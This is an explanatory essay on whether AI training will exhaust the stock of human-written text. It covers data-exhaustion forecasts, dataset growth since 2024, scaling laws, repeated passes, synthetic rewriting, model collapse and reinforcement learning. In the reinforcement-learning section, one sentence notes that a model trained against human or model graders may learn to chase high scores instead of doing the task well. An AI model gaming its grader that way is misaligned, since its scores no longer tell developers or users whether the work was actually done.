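Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The simple formula gives almost the same range at the extremes of their inputs, from early 2026 (a stock of 100 trillion tokens and 3-fold growth) to early 2031 (1,000 trillion tokens and 1.9-fold growth).

Their own model is more elaborate. It treats every input as a range and lets the stock grow by up to 10% a year. It also gives equal weight to two projections of dataset size. One continues the past trend, and the other starts from the compute that developers are likely to have. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a much-cited 2022 study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. With K operations, the best dataset size is therefore

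D = √(20K/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would require about 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock. The compute projection follows the past trend until about 2030 and then slows because chips, electricity and money are limited.

The team estimated that adding private messages and closed platforms would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They put the total including this text at 3,000 trillion tokens, compared with an upper estimate of about 1,000 trillion for the indexed web. Tripling the stock adds 1.25 years in the simple formula. A growing stock and slowing demand both lengthen the delay, which probably accounts for the remaining three months. Using their median of 510 trillion for the indexed web instead, the increase would be almost sixfold and the simple formula would give two years. Even a large error in these totals changes the delay only slightly. If the messaging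 estimate is too low by a third, as the arithmetic in the previous section suggests, correcting it adds about ten weeks.

How fast demand grows matters far more than the size of the stock. The table gives years from spring 2024, with demand starting at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens.

| Yearly growth of the largest dataset | Stock of 150 trillion | 400 trillion | 800 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
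| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 2.4-fold | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 3.7-fold | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

If growth slows from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold, the 400 trillion tokens last until 2032. Finding ten times as much text would delay exhaustion by less than this slowdown would.

Progress can continue after a run uses the whole stock, because a developer can still train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as up to a hundredfold increase in compute would if text were unlimited. It would take between a hundred and a thousand times as much compute, and progress would continue for another three to six years at a slowing rate.

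### Training small models on more text

Many developers train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. This wastes some compute during training, but it produces a smaller model that needs less compute each time someone uses it. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, almost 11 times the recommendation.

A developer who trains at five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters, which Villalobos and colleagues consider reasonable for the largest models, needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. In the simple formula, this brings exhaustion forward by 11 months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate one year in their main text and "one or two years" in their conclusion.

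Newer designs can use even more text for a given amount of compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, by the six-operations rule. For that much compute, the formula for the best dataset size gives fewer than 6 trillion tokens. The 20-token rule comes from models that use every parameter on every token, so it is a poor guide to how much text these newer models need.

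### How fast have datasets grown since 2024?

An Epoch AI table lists dataset sizes up to August 2025. For later models, developers' reports are the best source. *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe two of these models, each trained on a good deal of Korean text or built by Korean developers. *Kimi K2* (2025) covers an earlier Chinese model.

| Model | Published | Training tokens (trillions) |
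|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30, images and video included |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 |

The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly on trend. None of these later models had a larger disclosed dataset than Qwen3. Had the trend continued, the largest dataset would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026. Instead, it grew from 15 to 36 trillion in the 26 months after Llama 3, or 1.5-fold a year, which is the slow case in the earlier table.

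Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the trend is higher, with language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would use up 400 trillion tokens by late 2026. But the estimate draws on a list that goes back to 2010 and includes many small research models. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Qwen3, the largest datasets on that list grew about 2.5-fold a year, so the lower figure seems a better guide to the largest runs.

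Token counts are not perfectly comparable either. Motif 3's tokenizer sometimes merges several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers tested. The totals also include text that people didn't write. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text among the training data for a family of open models, and about 16 terabytes of mathematics, code, reasoning and similar material, some of it rewritten by machine. If other developers use similar mixtures, demand for human text has grown more slowly than the totals have.

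### What developers don't disclose

The table lists models that their developers release for download. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the dataset sizes of their leading models, so the largest datasets of 2026 may well be missing. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for the same reason.

Partial disclosure causes problems too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining from one release to the next, gives credit for disclosing dataset size only if the developer breaks it down by type of data. Meta's total for Llama 4 combines text with images and video, so it would not earn that credit.

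Training compute gives a rough idea of how large the undisclosed datasets might be. The largest training run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its main findings was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the 20-token rule, that run would need about 41 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run kept that pace after Grok 4, the matching dataset would be about 120 trillion tokens in November 2026. If the dataset then grew 2.4-fold a year, it would equal the 400-trillion-token stock in spring 2028, in line with the original forecast.

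Inferences of this kind can be badly wrong. Epoch AI lists one dataset much larger than Qwen3's, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI never published that number. Dividing the model's estimated compute by six times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token gives a figure close to this. That method counts all the compute as pretraining and repeated passes as new text.

### Compute for reinforcement learning

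Some of that compute now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. This requires tasks and a way to score the answers, but very little new text. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. This gives developers a strong reason to spend more on reinforcement learning.

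A few developers have said how much compute they use after pretraining. xAI said at Grok 4's launch that it had used reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If that means reinforcement learning took half of the total compute, the implied size of Grok 4's dataset falls from 41 trillion tokens to 29 trillion. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that the compute used after pretraining for its V3.2 model was more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. The share varies widely between developers, and two cases are not enough to establish a trend.

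A one-time shift of half a developer's compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the text it needs by a factor of √2, which postpones exhaustion by only about five months. Under the 20-token rule, pretraining compute could grow no more than 2.25-fold a year if dataset growth were to slow to 1.5-fold. If total compute kept growing fivefold a year, pretraining's share would then have to fall by more than half every year, from 100% to about 9% in three years. So a shift to reinforcement learning could explain a pause in dataset growth, but probably not a slowdown lasting a decade.

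### Is slower growth an escape or a symptom?

Oil forecasts made before 1973 failed partly because demand slowed, and this forecast could fail in the same way. If the largest dataset in mid-2026 was about 36 trillion tokens and keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, it will not reach 400 trillion until 2032, the end of the paper's range. If 2.4-fold annual growth resumes, it will reach that size in early 2029.

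But datasets may also have stopped growing because good text is hard to find. By the previous section's lower estimate, based on Nemotron-CC, the indexed web contains only about 38 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. If that estimate is right, a shortage could make datasets level off at about the size of Qwen3's. Without a public price for text, it is hard to tell such a shortage from weak demand.

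DeepSeek's recent models suggest that developers can still expand their training datasets. Its dataset grew from about 15 trillion tokens for V3, in December 2024, to 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The company says it built a larger multilingual collection, prioritized long documents such as scientific papers, and filtered out mass-produced pages. Growing this much while becoming more selective about web pages would be difficult if usable text were nearly gone. However, the added material also includes code and mathematics, and DeepSeek does not say how much of the total was written by people.

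## What can take the place of new human text?

A developer with plenty of compute but little new text can train a larger model, go over the same text more times, generate text with a model, or have the model practise on tasks that a program can mark. As with ferrite magnets and synthetic ammonia, the questions are whether the substitute does the same job, what it costs, how much of it there is, and whether making it requires the scarce material.

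### Can a larger model make up for missing text?

The 20-token rule comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for how well a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

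If D is fixed, a larger model reduces only A/N^a, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b. Increasing D from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 150 trillion lowers B/D^b from about 0.084 to about 0.044, and this floor from 1.774 to 1.734. The table applies the formula to a model the size of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version.

| Change to the model | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| None (70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 1.857 |
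| 10 times the text | 1.818 |
| 10 times the parameters | 1.812 |
| 100 times the parameters | 1.791 |
| Infinitely many parameters | 1.774 |
| 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text | 1.772 |

Training with a hundred times the compute, split evenly between parameters and text, would lower the loss slightly more than training an infinitely large model on the original text. The differences look small because they are averaged over every token, including the many that even a poor model predicts easily.

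In Dasgupta and Heal's terms, the exponents imply an elasticity of substitution between parameters and text of about 0.75. Since this is below one, text is essential. But this type of formula gives an elasticity below one for any positive exponents, so Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this result when they chose the formula.

The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. With the new constants (E = 1.82, B = 2,085, b = 0.366), the penalty for limited text is only 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.014 at 150 trillion. By this estimate, developers have less to gain from more text, though the standard error of B is more than half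 of B.

Both sets of constants come from runs on at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Llama 3 used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the original data and found that its predictions worsened as it was extrapolated to more compute. The floor also applies only to the training methods of 2022 and to models that see each token once.

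### Repeated passes

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the formula to repeated text. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R\* is a constant they estimated at about 15.

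| Passes | Equivalent amount of unique text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Each pass over the same text takes the same compute, so 40 passes take ten times as much compute as four but provide only four times the benefit. The first few passes worked well in experiments. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

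Epoch AI's stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes about four passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens. At the maximum of 16 passes, the stock would be 1,600 trillion tokens, which would delay exhaustion by another 19 months if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year.

Newer measurements suggest that repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this would take about 25 passes.

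That formula also cannot account for harm from repetition, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw some of their models get worse after too many passes. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the same amount of unique text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

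This is a problem for a developer whose compute grows while its text does not. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using extra compute for both more passes and more parameters, with slightly more going to passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. Beyond a certain amount of compute, it recommends a larger model and fewer passes. Even four passes may be worth less than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens and found that a second pass was nearly as good as new text. Four passes, however, were worth about 3.4 times the unique text for a model with 59 million parameters and 2.8 times for one with a billion. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the figures may not carry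 over exactly. A plan that relies on 20 or 30 passes has much weaker support than one that relies on two.

### Scarce text and ample compute

Better training methods can reduce overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually made the model worse, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

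They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with it, performance kept improving with model size. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, known as ensembling, helped even more. Three 300-million-parameter models together outperformed the team's estimated limit for a single model of any size. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

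The team estimated that the full method had the same effect as training on 5.17 times as much text, but that estimate is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, which nobody can train. Llama 3's training set was also 75,000 times larger than the one in the experiment. The team predicts a similar benefit at larger scales by extrapolation, but no one has tested that prediction near commercial scale.

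Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give a better idea of how much computation it takes to learn more from the same text. On 100 million tokens, an earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations, and the loss rose with more computation. By adjusting settings such as weight decay to each model's size and combining several models' predictions, they brought the loss below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, and it was still falling.

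Under the 20-token rule, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have 5 million parameters and take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations to train. The result took about 33,000 times that much compute. Applying the same multiple to 15 trillion tokens would take more than 4,000 times the compute of Grok 4, which developers would reach in about 2030 if compute kept growing fivefold a year. Part of the gain takes less compute, since the method had already reached 3.27 with a tenth as much. So the floor in the 2022 formula is not absolute, and compute can replace some text, but it takes a lot of compute to do so.

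Diffusion language models may learn more from repeated text than standard language models do. Standard models predict text from left to right, while diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden anywhere in a passage, so each pass over the same text gives them a different prediction task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated training on 100 million tokens reduced the loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for standard ones. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes, and it overtook a standard model trained in the same way.

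It is unclear how much of this benefit is specific to diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to the random hiding of tokens and finds that standard models can match it with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. Ni and colleagues also added noise to standard models, but it did not close the gap in their tests. Randomness during training still seems to help models learn more from old text.

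### Rewriting web pages

Many developers now have a model rewrite web pages, for example as encyclopaedia articles or as questions and answers, and mix the results with the originals. Rewriting is cheap. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation as four operations per parameter of the rewriting model for each new token. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model used in the paper, a million tokens take about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. On a chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that costs about 4 cents, whereas hiring people to write the same amount would cost about $3,400.

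Synthetic text can also be produced at large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different prompts, rewriting models and source pages under controlled conditions, then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens and 4.4 trillion original ones.

Rewritten text can add much less than its length suggests. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document in a 200-million-token collection up to 32 times. Together the 32 versions were about 18 times as long as the original text, but they helped only as much as 48% more real text would have, and the benefit had almost stopped growing. When the team instead split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how one piece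 led to the next, the benefit was equivalent to 80% more real text. This method also added to the benefit of ensembling.

Even this gain may come partly from text outside the collection. Llama 3.1 8B had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its versions could include facts and phrasing from that text. Roberts and colleagues' first experiment shows this borrowing clearly. Their rewriting model had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a good deal of code, while the web pages it rewrote contained little code. Training on rewrites alone halved the loss on code, from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. A company building the world's most capable model has no more capable model to use for rewriting.

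A second experiment removed the outside help. The team took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriting model on them alone, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the text and its rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone, no matter how many passes that model made over the text. Rewriting can therefore help without any additional human text, perhaps because each version presents the same facts in a different way. But each rewritten token takes about two-thirds more compute to use, since the rewriting model is as large as the one being trained.

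The best share of rewrites in the training data grew with compute. In the first experiment, when the goal was to predict general web text, it was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². A model trained only on rewrites predicted this text less well than one trained on the 32% mixture. Rewriting gets more training data out of a collection, but original pages still make up most of the best mixture for general text.

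### Text that models write from scratch

A model can also write new text without a source page. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewritten Common Crawl pages with newly written, textbook-style material. With larger training budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds natural text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Textbook-style material alone did notably worse than natural text on many subjects. The best share of rewritten pages was around 30%, close to what Roberts and colleagues found a year later.

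Microsoft has gone furthest in using synthetic text. About 40% of the training tokens for its Phi-4 model, released in December 2024, came from synthetic datasets, and another 15% from rewritten web pages. The model was strong at mathematics and reasoning for its size, but models that Microsoft trained mostly on synthetic text did worse at recalling facts. Microsoft also based many of the synthetic exercises on passages that people had written, so the material was not entirely new.

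Other developers disclose less. Alibaba says its models wrote trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, including textbooks and code, but doesn't give an exact share. Kimi K2's developers describe a small test of how rewriting text affects what a model remembers. A model trained once on each of ten different versions of the same material answered 28.9% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the share of synthetic text in their leading models' training data, so outsiders can't tell how far it has replaced human writing.

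### Does training on machine-written text ruin a model?

A well-known experiment seemed to show that language models get worse when trained on text generated by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on encyclopaedia text, had it produce a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the variety of the original text, starting with rare material, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

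Rare material can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular fact, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn it.

In the main experiments, each new dataset replaced the old one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when developers keep the original text and add each generation's output to it. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65.

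Accumulation is much closer to what developers do, since they keep their old collections. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model that avoids collapse can still end up worse than one trained only on real data if too much synthetic data accumulates. Synthetic text is therefore safest as an addition to human text, which developers have to keep.

### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

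Reinforcement learning needs very little new text and works best on mathematics problems with a known answer, programs that must pass tests, and formal proofs that software can verify. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model this way without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

That model had first been pretrained on almost 15 trillion tokens, and the method would have failed without them. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so the model must already succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is under 2%. An untrained model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token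 answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

Programs can learn some games without pretraining. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. This works in chess because a position usually allows only a few dozen legal moves, and even random games end in a result that the program can learn from. Most writing involves far more choices at each step, and random attempts at it don't produce a result that a program can learn from.

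Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model already knows. In one 2025 experiment, practice on a single mathematics problem raised a small model's score on a standard test from 36% to 74%, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability. Another team found that models not trained for reasoning could often match their reinforcement-trained versions if allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem. NVIDIA researchers then trained a model for longer and found that it could solve some problems that the original failed on every attempt. These models were fairly small, and the results may not apply to the much longer training that companies do now.

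The method teaches a model little for the amount of computation it uses. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and the model may have to generate thousands of tokens to get it, whereas in pretraining it learns something from almost every token. A model also can't learn the date of a treaty or how people speak in Lagos from such marks. For history, law or literary criticism, developers need human graders or models that imitate them, and the model being trained may learn to get high scores instead of doing the task well.

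For mathematics and programming, though, this is probably the most promising substitute. The human text it depends on is mainly text that developers already have, and they can start any number of new rounds of practice from the same pretrained model.

### Code, images and video

Developers had already added code to their collections. Muennighoff and colleagues found that they could replace half of a natural-language dataset with Python code without hurting performance on ordinary language tasks, which in effect doubled the data. People wrote that code too, so although it adds to the supply, developers still depend on human writing.

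Video is far more plentiful. If people upload 500 hours to YouTube every minute, and a model samples one frame per second at 258 tokens each, a year's uploads come to about 240 trillion tokens. But this total greatly overstates what a model could learn. Most frames are nearly identical to the one before, and an hour of video contains about 11,000 tokens of speech, compared with more than 900,000 tokens of pictures.

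A model can learn from pictures and video what a sprained ankle looks like or how a cup falls, which is useful for robots and for answering questions about photographs. There is much less evidence that it can learn from them to follow a legal argument or write a clear paragraph. For those skills, the most useful part of a video is often its transcript, which is human language.
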